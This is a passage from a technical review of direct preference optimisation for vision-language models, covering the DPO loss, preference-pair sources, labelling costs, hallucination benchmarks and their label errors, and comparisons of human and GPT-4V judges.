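# How much preference data vision-language models need for direct preference optimisation

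## How DPO learns from pairs of answers about images, and how the results are measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a question and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text. Researchers soon applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and answer in text, mainly to stop them from describing things that are not in the picture. Producing the comparisons takes money or computing time, and the published sets for VLMs run from about a thousand pairs to about three million. How many pairs a model needs and whether anybody has to label them depend on what each pair contributes to training and how reliably tests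 measure the effect.

### Why vision-language models hallucinate

A VLM consists of an encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a network that connects the two (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them using images with captions. Finally, they fine-tune the combined model on questions about images with example answers. In this last step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns only to reproduce the example answers.

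VLMs' answers are fluent but fairly often wrong. A hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support. Models tend to hallucinate objects that are common in photographs or that often appear with something in the image. Li and colleagues tested four VLMs on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 classes of object. On average, between 42% and 55% of the objects that a model invented for an image belonged to the ten most common classes in the collection. In images with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten classes that most often appear with one.

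The causes of this are less settled. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists three explanations from earlier work: training data with errors and too little variety, attention to the image that weakens as the model writes, and detail that the vision encoder loses. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem partly to SFT. The people who write the example answers do not know what the VLM can make out in the image, so the model learns to state details confidently whether or not it has visual evidence for them.

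Removing poor examples from SFT data may not be enough to improve a VLM. Sun and colleagues used a model trained to score answers to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of the SFT data for LLaVA, an open VLM. They then retrained LLaVA on the rest, but its results on three benchmarks, two of which test for hallucination, hardly changed. They suspected that the filter was weak, but also that SFT gives a model no negative feedback on its own errors. Preference training, which normally follows SFT, adds a rejected answer to every example.

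### From a comparison to a loss

Suppose every answer $y$ to an input $x$ (here an image and a question) has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a judge picks the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

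Only the difference matters. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 13 and 11.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can write down the solution of that second problem. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model (a frozen copy of the model from before preference training) and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drifting, the best model is

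$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a question, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

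$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. Logarithms are natural. The log-ratio of an answer, $h(y)$, is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The full expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

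With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on a single pair starts at $\ln 2=0.693$, because the model equals its reference before the first update, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the rejected answer's to −3, the chosen answer is about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin is now $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss has fallen to $-\ln\sigma(0.5)=0.474$.

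Log-ratios of −5 and −10 would give the same margin and loss, although both answers would be less probable than at the start. So a falling loss does not show that the model has become more likely to give the chosen answer. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, has the same limitation.

### What a single pair contributes

The gradient shows how hard each pair pushes on the model. Writing $m$ for the margin, Rafailov and colleagues' expression becomes

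$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed difference moves the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the weight of each pair's update. It is 0.5 at the start and $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$ for the pair above, so that pair now has about three quarters of its initial weight.

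If the two answers in a pair are identical, the bracket is zero. The loss for that pair stays at 0.693 and its weight at 0.5 however long training lasts, and the model learns nothing from it. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes), so when two answers begin the same way, the terms for the shared opening cancel and the signal comes only from the first difference onward. This is the appeal of a hard negative, a rejected answer that matches the chosen one in length and style but differs in the error. When two answers differ in length, tone and content, the gradient acts on all three at once.

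A pair that the model already separates well adds little too. If the two log-ratios are 50 apart, the margin is 5 and the weight is 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Adding a thousand such pairs barely changes the model. But if the model has learned to tell the answers apart and the label is the wrong way round, the margin can be −5, which gives a weight of 0.993. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of the amount of training signal, which can be much lower or higher than the count implies.

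The choice of $\beta$ also matters. With $\beta=0.5$ instead of 0.1, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.076, so the push weakens while the model is still close to its reference. In the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) tried four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.5, along with several learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, and reported the best result for each method. Two experiments on the same pairs can give different results because of these settings alone.

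### Where the pairs come from

Amirloo and colleagues classify preference datasets by how the preferences arise. In one category, ranked pairs, a judge orders several sampled answers. Sun and colleagues, for example, sampled answers from their own SFT model and asked crowdworkers to choose whichever of two answers had fewer hallucinations, even if both contained errors, and to break ties by helpfulness. The chosen answer in a ranked pair can therefore be wrong about the image, but DPO still raises its probability relative to the rejected answer.

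For constructed pairs, an editor corrects a bad answer or puts errors into a good one. The edit determines which answer is labelled as better, and the two answers stay similar. But a model can learn to recognise the edits without using the image. Amirloo and colleagues got worse models when a reader could spot the inserted errors without looking at the image.

An answer is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, or would produce it with reasonable probability, and off-policy otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples both answers from the reference model. Where that is impossible, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data. Amirloo and colleagues point out that most preference sets for VLMs do not come from the model that later trains on them. Even pairs that a model generated itself gradually become off-policy as training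 changes it. Online DPO avoids this by sampling new answers during training, but it needs a judge throughout. Whether a pair is on-policy depends on which model is being trained, so Sun and colleagues' comparisons, which were on-policy for their own SFT model, may not be for the next VLM that uses them. OPA-DPO, covered later, addresses answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

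### Who pays for the label

A label is any outside information that indicates which answer is better. It can be a human judgement, a model's judgement, a reused reference answer or a checkable result. All four have drawbacks, some of them easy to overlook.

Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, or 30 cents each. The annotators judged each pair of answers but did not record where the errors were.

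Using a model to judge answers requires fees or computing time, and the model can make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI vision-language model used as the judge for several preference datasets, and found that 30.7% of its image descriptions contained at least one hallucinated object. This gives little reason to treat its judgements as ground truth, although its error rate may differ when it compares two descriptions instead of writing one.

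The term "label-free" needs the most care when a method reuses reference answers. Amirloo and colleagues propose a method that hides most of the image from the model to provoke a bad answer, and takes the answer from the SFT data as the good one. They accurately describe it as needing no *additional* annotation and no external model. But the SFT answers come from LLaVA's training set, where GPT-4 wrote them from human-annotated captions and object positions, without access to the images. The method therefore still depends on earlier human annotation and a proprietary model. Sun and colleagues add that some of these answers do not match their images and that automatic filters do not easily catch the mismatches, so a reused reference answer can itself be a hallucination.

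Preference pairs seem easiest to build from questions with known answers, because a program can compare any number of sampled answers with the correct one. Sun and colleagues did this with yes/no questions from VQA-v2 and multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, two existing datasets with human annotations. The check works only for short, closed-ended answers, which leaves out the long descriptions in which VLMs hallucinate most.

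### The benchmarks

Seven tests recur in the experiments on VLMs. The first five measure hallucination. The last two measure whether the model is still useful.

| Benchmark | Task for the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no questions on whether an object is in the image; 500 COCO images, three splits of 3,000 questions | Accuracy and F1 |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 open questions, each on a different image | Rating by GPT-4; share of answers with hallucinations |
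| CHAIR | Captions for images with known objects (a metric, with no fixed size) | Share of mentioned objects that are absent; share of captions with such an object |
| Object HalBench | Captions for COCO images | CHAIR, with a GPT model helping to find the objects |
| AMBER | Descriptions of 1,004 images, plus yes/no questions on objects, attributes and relations | CHAIR, coverage and others for descriptions; F1 for questions |
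| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | Free-form answers to instructions | Helpfulness and completeness |
| MM-Vet | Questions that need knowledge and visual reasoning | Correctness of the answers |

Li and colleagues built POPE as a simpler alternative to grading captions. Half of its questions concern objects that are in the picture, and half concern objects that are absent. The random split chooses absent objects at random, the popular split from the most common classes, and the adversarial split from classes that usually accompany what is in the picture. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). All three splits share the same questions about present objects, so the 9,000 questions include at most 6,000 different ones. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025)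 used a wider version with 27,000 questions on three image collections. POPE was still in use in 2026, when *ESC*, on a method by which VLMs correct themselves, used the 9,000-question version.

POPE's answer key is poor, though. In most of Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, POPE scores levelled off between 86% and 88%, even when results on other benchmarks improved. They checked 100 answers marked wrong and found that for about 20 of these 100 apparent errors, the official answer was incorrect or disputable, for instance on whether a certain vehicle counts as a car.

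In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) counted the errors in POPE's labels by having two people relabel all 500 images. Among questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among those with the answer "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The imbalance matters because a model that correctly says an object is absent loses a point if the official answer is "yes". Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models considerably. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The version of InternVL2.5-26B with further preference training scored 1.3 points below the original model on the old labels and 3.1 points below it on the new ones. Many preference experiments report gains or losses of only a point or two on POPE, and differences that small could come from the faulty labels.

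*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a later hallucination benchmark, was checked more carefully at the outset. People reviewed a sample of its labels and found 95.3% of the "present" labels and 99.1% of the "absent" labels valid. As in POPE, the "present" labels were less reliable.

MMHal-Bench has a different weakness, which is that its judge cannot see the images. Sun and colleagues wrote one question for each combination of eight question types and twelve topics, choosing questions on which the original LLaVA failed. Text-only GPT-4 grades the answers against a human reference answer and a list of objects in the image. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. When Amirloo and colleagues compared the wins and losses of two models, they disagreed with GPT-4's verdict in 21 of 96 cases. The second figure is more relevant to an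 experimenter who wants to know which of two models is better. In a typical error, GPT-4 counted a correct detail as invented because the reference answer did not mention it.

To fix this, they gave the image to a newer judge, GPT-4o. This change can reverse a conclusion. One of their trained models scored below the untrained one with the text-only judge (2.80 against 2.95) but above it when the judge had the image (2.99 against 2.75). The test is also so small that one changed verdict moves the hallucination rate by about a percentage point, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

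### Short answers and low hallucination scores

CHAIR has two forms. CHAIR$_I$ divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of objects mentioned, and CHAIR$_S$ divides the number of captions with a hallucinated object by the total number of captions. If a caption names five objects and one is not in the image, its CHAIR$_I$ is 20%. A model that names only the two most obvious objects would score 0, though it may be no better at recognising objects.

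The effect is large. When Li and colleagues changed LLaVA's prompt from "generate a short caption" to "provide a brief description", the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the average length rose from 64 to 91. InstructBLIP, the best model in their comparison, wrote captions about an eighth as long as LLaVA's on the first prompt.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well on MMHal-Bench. Amirloo and colleagues consider this a general risk of preference training, since a model can lower its hallucination score by saying less. They found that both CHAIR and Object HalBench were noisy and that the matching procedure missed obvious hallucinations. They recommend also reporting recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

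AMBER includes a Cover score, which is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. Its Hal score is the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object, and its Cog score tracks objects that annotators expected a model to imagine. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned 49.4%. A smaller share of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were false (4.6% against 5.5%), but a larger share of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object (30.7% against 23.6%).

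A model that has only become terse should score lower on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, and one that has lost knowledge or reasoning should score lower on MM-Vet. Neither benchmark shows directly whether an improvement comes from the image. Running the test again without the pictures is a more direct check. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) did this for MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected to require the image. On 20.2% of the questions, three VLMs were, on average, exactly as accurate without the image, compared with the 17.0% expected by chance alone. The method does not carry over to POPE as it stands, because its measure of how much a question depends on the image did no better than chance at recovering the categories of HallusionBench, which also uses yes/no questions.

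## Human labels: 1,400 corrections, 10,000 rankings and 120,000 comparisons

Human annotators supplied the first preference labels for VLMs. In 2023, crowdworkers chose the better of two answers for LLaVA-RLHF, while annotators for RLHF-V corrected the mistakes in a single answer. RLHF-V used 1,400 examples, compared with LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000, and reported a better model. This suggests that a few detailed labels can be as useful as many simpler ones, but the two projects differed in much more than their labels. A third dataset, from 2025, has 120,000 comparisons and is complicated in a different way, because much stronger models wrote the answers that people ranked.

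### 10,000 rankings and a weak reward model

Sun and colleagues held back 10,000 conversations from LLaVA's training data, had their SFT model answer the last question in each again, and recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one of the worked examples in the instructions, both answers describe a busy street. The first includes nonexistent vehicles, and the second includes a nonexistent man with an umbrella. The second wins because it has fewer errors.

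In another example, the label contradicts the explanation. The picture shows a cat asleep on a couch. According to the explanation, the first answer wrongly says the cat's paws are tucked under its chest when they are in front of it, and the second answer is factual. Yet the first answer is labelled as the one with fewer hallucinations. The mistake may be only in the published appendix and not in what the crowdworkers saw, but it shows how one wrong choice reverses a whole training example.

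Sun and colleagues used the rankings for RLHF, not DPO, with about 72,000 questions in the reinforcement learning stage. In early runs the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and the VLM learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model five captions for each COCO image, or A-OKVQA's rationales for its questions. They also penalised length and rewarded correct answers to closed questions. The finished model therefore depended on many more human annotations than the 10,000 rankings.

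The results before and after reinforcement learning were as follows (MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability).

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after SFT | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% | 81.5 | 51.4 |
| 13B, after SFT | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% | 82.8 | 57.5 |
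| 13B, after reinforcement learning | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% | 81.9 | 60.1 |

The answers became more helpful, but hallucinations did not become less common. The test was so small that the hallucination rates are best treated as unchanged. The MMHal-Bench score could still rise because the judge also considers how informative an answer is.

An ablation on the 7B model suggests that the rankings contributed little to the MMHal-Bench gain. Without the extra facts, a larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 87.8 to 93.4 but left MMHal-Bench at 1.8, the same as after SFT. Only the version with the extra facts reached 2.1. Sun and colleagues' headline 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench is relative to other models. Most of the 13B model's gain over the original LLaVA came from better SFT data, which raised the score from 1.11 to 2.43. Reinforcement learning then added 0.10.

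This is weak evidence about DPO, though, because DPO has no separate reward model for the VLM to exploit. The same 10,000 rankings might have helped either more or less if used as DPO pairs.

### What a correction adds to a ranking

RLHF-V constructs each preference pair by having an annotator correct an answer. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that 41.2% of the errors in the roughly 1,400 samples concern objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, with attributes, actions and other errors making up the rest. A metric such as CHAIR, which counts only invented objects, would miss more than half of what the annotators corrected.

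A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Suppose an annotator checks an answer with 20 statements, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Marking the wrong ones carries about 9.4 bits on average, before counting the replacement text. With these invented but plausible numbers, 1,400 corrections carry about 13,000 bits and 10,000 rankings carry at most 10,000, so the smaller set could easily be more informative.

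Corrections can also focus DPO on the error. In the example of the sleeping cat, a correction would change only a few words about the paws, so the gradient would act mainly on those words. The two ranked answers also differ in whether they mention cats' preference for snug spaces and their mother's womb, so a model trained on that ranking would also learn from differences unrelated to the error. But because a corrected answer has mostly the same content as the original, the model learns little from the pair about what a more helpful answer would include.

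RLHF-V's loss, dense DPO, concentrates the training signal further by giving the corrected segments more weight. Let $C$ be the tokens in the segments that differ between the two answers and $U$ the unchanged ones. Dense DPO replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\rightarrow\;\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in U}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in C}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

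Here $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $\gamma>1$ sets the extra weight. The replacement applies to both the model in training and the reference model, and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same. If an answer has 100 tokens, 5 of them corrected, and $\gamma=5$, the corrected tokens have 25/120 of the total weight, or 21% instead of 5%.

The weighting matters mostly for what comes after the first correction. Shared words before it cancel, as in any DPO pair, but those after it do not cancel exactly because they follow different text, and in a long answer these differences can add up. Dividing by $N$ also keeps long answers from producing larger margins just because they have more tokens.

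### Does RLHF-V's win isolate the corrections?

RLHF-V reported that the 1,400 corrected answers cut its base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%, and that the resulting model beat LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on 10,000 rankings. The comparison cannot show how many rankings one correction is worth, even though LLaVA-RLHF used about seven times as many labels.

The two projects started from different base models, and a model that hallucinates less to begin with has an advantage whatever labels it gets. They also trained differently. RLHF-V used its weighted DPO loss, while LLaVA-RLHF used its rankings to train a reward model that its developers found too weak without captions. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated no less than its own SFT model, so RLHF-V may have beaten it because the reinforcement learning worked badly, not because rankings are a poor kind of label. Isolating the effect of the labels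 would require training the same base model with the same loss on either corrections or rankings for the same images. Two later experiments are closer to this. One retrains another VLM on the RLHF-V pairs, and the other, V-DPO, compares those pairs with synthetic ones.

The 1,400 corrections may not have been cheaper to collect than the 10,000 rankings. Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on the rankings, or $0.30 each, so the corrections would cost less in total only if each cost under $2.14, about seven times the price of a ranking. A correction might well take seven times as long as a ranking, because the annotator has to find every error in a long description and write the right version instead of just picking a winner.

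### 120,000 comparisons of stronger models' answers

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued that existing human-labelled sets were too narrow and too small, with most having fewer than 10,000 samples. They started from 10 million questions with images, grouped the images by similarity, and sampled across the groups to get varied material, including charts, mathematics and text in images. Adding video and safety questions brought the total to about 30,000. For the image and safety questions, they collected answers from two open 72-billion-parameter VLMs and two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

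More than 50 annotators then worked for two months, while eight experts checked samples and sent poor ones back. The annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, gave a written reason, and ranked all the answers to a question. If several answers were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one. If several were equally good, they added errors to one to make a rejected answer. The set therefore mixes ranked and constructed pairs.

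Labelling took more than 8 minutes on average for each of the 9,575 questions with long answers, or over 1,270 hours for those questions alone.

Zhang and colleagues get 120,000 comparisons by using every pair of answers with different ranks, so four ranked answers yield six pairs. These pairs partly repeat each other, because four answers can be ordered in only 24 ways, which gives at most 4.6 bits of information rather than six. The set has only a quarter as many distinct images and questions as pairs.

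Many of these pairs join answers with neighbouring ranks, where the difference is slight. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of each pair with a reward model, which they trained on the same human data. If $\delta$ is the difference between its scores for the chosen and the rejected answer, the pair gets its own $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\big(1+w\,(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\beta_0=0.1$. The constant $w$ limits how far $\beta$ can rise above $\beta_0$, and $k$ sets how quickly it rises as the difference grows. With $w=0.5$ and $k=0.5$, a difference of 2 gives $\beta=0.132$, and no pair goes above 0.15. A larger $\beta$ gives a pair a stronger effect on training at first, but that effect also fades sooner. Because $\beta$ cannot fall below $\beta_0$, a pair still trains the VLM at normal strength when the reward model's scores contradict the human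 ranking. The method therefore favours clear pairs without removing doubtful ones.

### Broad gains, with little change in hallucination

Zhang and colleagues trained three small VLMs and tested them on 27 benchmarks. These are some of the results for the largest, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a 2024 successor to LLaVA.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision (conversation), win rate | 15.2 | 37.2 |
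| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| MathVerse | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| MMStar | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial split | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour, average of six tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |

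The results are similar to those of LLaVA-RLHF. Conversation improved a lot, and the MMHal-Bench score rose, but the share of answers with hallucinations did not change. The gain on POPE is smaller than the error rate in POPE's labels. The improvement on Object HalBench is real but modest for a dataset of this size, although the annotators were not judging hallucination alone.

About two thirds of the fall in unsafe behaviour comes from two tests of explicit or otherwise harmful material taken from VLGuard, a safety dataset that also supplied much of the safety training data. Zhang and colleagues write that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half, but their results show this only for the 7B model. The average fell from 65.4% to 47.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, and by less than a third for the third model, a small InternVL2.

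These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the human labels and how much from imitating stronger models. The chosen answers often came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and Zhang and colleagues added an SFT loss to DPO, which in effect trains the small model to imitate those answers. They chose the weight of this loss by search, and the smallest InternVL2 did better without it. A 7B model that imitates GPT-4o and Claude will probably get better at conversation regardless of who ranked the answers.

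It is also unclear how many pairs were necessary. Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations on a random fifth of the data, about 24,000 pairs, to save computing time, and warned of possible "minor performance discrepancies" from the full set. If the discrepancies are minor, that fifth would have brought most of the benefit.

### Human judges against machine judges

Zhang and colleagues argue strongly for using human annotators. They say models lack the fine perception needed to compare two similar answers and cannot give reliable reasons for a ranking. They also found that models handle faulty questions badly. One geometry question asks for the length of a side but leaves out information needed to calculate it. Two VLMs attempted it anyway, and a wrong attempt came first in the machine ranking. The human annotators noticed that the question had no answer.

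Their main experiment compares training on the human-labelled set with a form of self-improvement, in which LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote up to eight answers to each question and various reward models ranked them to make DPO pairs. Better reward models helped slightly, but results stayed well below those from the human-labelled pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small VLMs cannot yet improve themselves in all areas.

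But the source of the answers changed along with the labels. The 7B model wrote both answers in the self-improvement runs, while the answers in the human-labelled set came from stronger models or, after a tie, partly from the annotators. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the 7B model sometimes got all eight attempts wrong, which left no correct answer for any judge to choose. If it had a 5% chance of being right each time, eight attempts would include a correct answer only about a third of the time. The experiment shows the combined advantage of the human labels and the different answers. Measuring how much of that advantage comes from human judgement would require human rankings of the 7B model's own answers.

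In a smaller test that did hold the answers fixed, Zhang and colleagues set aside 170 pairs and counted how often different judges agreed with the human ranking. GPT-4o agreed on 74% of the pairs and matched the complete ranking for half of the questions. It agreed on 95% of pairs for long answers, 69% for multiple choice and only 56% for short answers, which is close to guessing. The long answers took people more than 8 minutes each, so if this result holds up, the human labels that took the most time were also the easiest to replace. But there were only about ten questions of each type, so one unusual question could change these figures considerably.

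The gap affects how many pairs a model needs. If the human ranking is correct and the judge's mistakes are random, a label that is right 74% of the time carries only 0.17 bits, against 0.71 bits for one that is right 95% of the time. It would take about six labels of 74% accuracy to match one perfect label. Machine labels are cheap, so collecting the extra ones can easily be worthwhile if their errors are random. But if GPT-4o consistently prefers a confident answer to an unanswerable question, more labels of the same kind will only reinforce that mistake in the trained model.

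The same 170 pairs test the value of detailed labels more cleanly than the comparison between RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF does. A reward model trained only on the rankings matched people's choices on 75% of the pairs. That rose to 79% when Zhang and colleagues also trained it on the annotators' written reasons, and to 85% when GPT-4o first expanded those reasons. The rise to 79% is within the noise for a test of this size, and the further rise to 85% is partly due to GPT-4o. But the model was trained on the same comparisons each time, so the extra information in the labels probably helped.

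The test also gives some idea of how consistent the annotators were. When given their written reasons, the reward model reproduced every ranking for the three types of image question, but only 69% of the pairs for safety. Either the annotators' safety rankings did not follow from the reasons they gave, or the model could not apply those reasons. The annotators had more trouble ranking responses, or at least explaining their rankings, when they were judging what a model should say rather than what was in the picture.

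The reward model reached 85% on test questions from the dataset it was trained on, but it is a less reliable substitute for people on other material. On a second benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues did not build, it averaged 50.2 against GPT-4o's 62.4, and the gap was wider on hallucination (50.5 against 67.6). All the machine judges in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, so the claim that people perceive finer differences would need retesting with newer models.

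### Human labels in 2026

Yu and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with MM-RLHF, call the cost of annotation a persistent problem. Some work from 2026 reuses older human labels. *Learning What Matters* (2026), on training reward models for VLMs, combines seven existing preference sets into a pool of about 414,000 samples. People labelled or checked most of the preferences in four of the sets, including RLHF-V and MM-RLHF, and AI models supplied the preferences in the other three. Several models then checked the pool for consistency, leaving about 321,000 samples.

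Despite its title, *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026) uses data generated by an automated pipeline rather than human labellers. Its benchmark tests whether a VLM can follow a user's preferences when it receives them along with the question. This differs from learning which of two answers people prefer.

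## Labels from proprietary models: VLFeedback, POVID and smaller sets

In late 2023, researchers began to get preference labels from proprietary models instead of people. One method is to have a model such as GPT-4V score several sampled answers, then use the scores to form ranked pairs. The other is to have the model add errors to a good answer or remove them from a bad one, which gives constructed pairs.

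Labels from proprietary models are cheap, but they make it harder to tell why a trained VLM improved. The proprietary model often writes some of the chosen answers as well as supplying the labels, so the VLM may have learned that model's preferences or just copied answers from a stronger model.

### 80,000 questions scored by GPT-4V

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced VLFeedback, a set of 80,258 instructions with images from nine existing datasets. For each instruction, they sampled answers from four VLMs out of a pool of 12, made up of GPT-4V and 11 open models. GPT-4V then rated every answer, using the image, from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics.

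The rule that turns scores into pairs is simple. The overall score of answer $i$ is the average of its three ratings, and the answer with the higher score is the chosen one:

$$s_i=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(s_i^{\text{help}}+s_i^{\text{faith}}+s_i^{\text{ethics}}\big),\qquad y_i\succ y_j\ \text{ if }\ s_i>s_j$$

Four answers give six pairs, minus any ties. Because the rule averages the ratings, a less faithful answer can win. Ratings of 5, 3 and 5 average 4.33 and beat ratings of 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. A narrow win also counts as much as a clear one. The ethics rating rarely decides which answer wins, since most of the models average above 4.7 on it.

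In *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the same team added 2,127 instructions designed to provoke harmful answers, bringing the set to 82,385 instructions and 399,400 pairs. Six pairs per instruction would make about 494,000 pairs, so roughly a fifth of the comparisons were presumably ties.

Li, Xie and colleagues put the price at $0.0003 per rating, or about $0.004 for the twelve ratings on one instruction. At that rate, GPT-4V's labels for the whole set cost about $330, compared with the $3,000 that Sun and colleagues paid for 10,000 human comparisons. The exact saving is unclear. The 2024 paper describes it as a factor of 45, but its table prices a human label at 50 cents, which implies a factor of 125. At the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues reported, the factor would be 75. Labels are no longer the main expense, since one training run took up to 20 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, which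 would cost up to $640 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

### GPT-4V's agreement with people

One published pair is about whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. The chosen answer says there isn't one, and the rejected answer says it hangs on the right side of the image. GPT-4V gave the chosen answer full marks and gave the rejected answer 1 for faithfulness, but all the human annotators thought the rejected answer was correct. DPO on this pair would teach a VLM to overlook a visible object.

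In the 2023 paper, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 83.1% of 100 comparisons. In the 2024 paper, it agreed with them on 76% of 200, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. For the provocative instructions, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. GPT-4V therefore seems about as good as a single volunteer at judging overall quality.

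Even with equal agreement, the labels can differ in usefulness, because GPT-4V may repeat the same mistake throughout the set. Li, Xie and colleagues warn that it may rate long but inaccurate answers too highly. In another published pair, it rated a rambling description of cows in a barn above a one-sentence answer, although all the annotators thought the long description contained hallucinations.

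GPT-4V also rated its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70, compared with just under 4 for the best open model. Much of that lead is probably deserved, but a preference for its own style could account for some of it. Another oddity is that LLaVA-1.5-13B's average fell from 3.98 in the 2023 paper to 3.06 in the 2024 one, while no other model's average moved by more than 0.14.

### Learning preferences or copying GPT-4V

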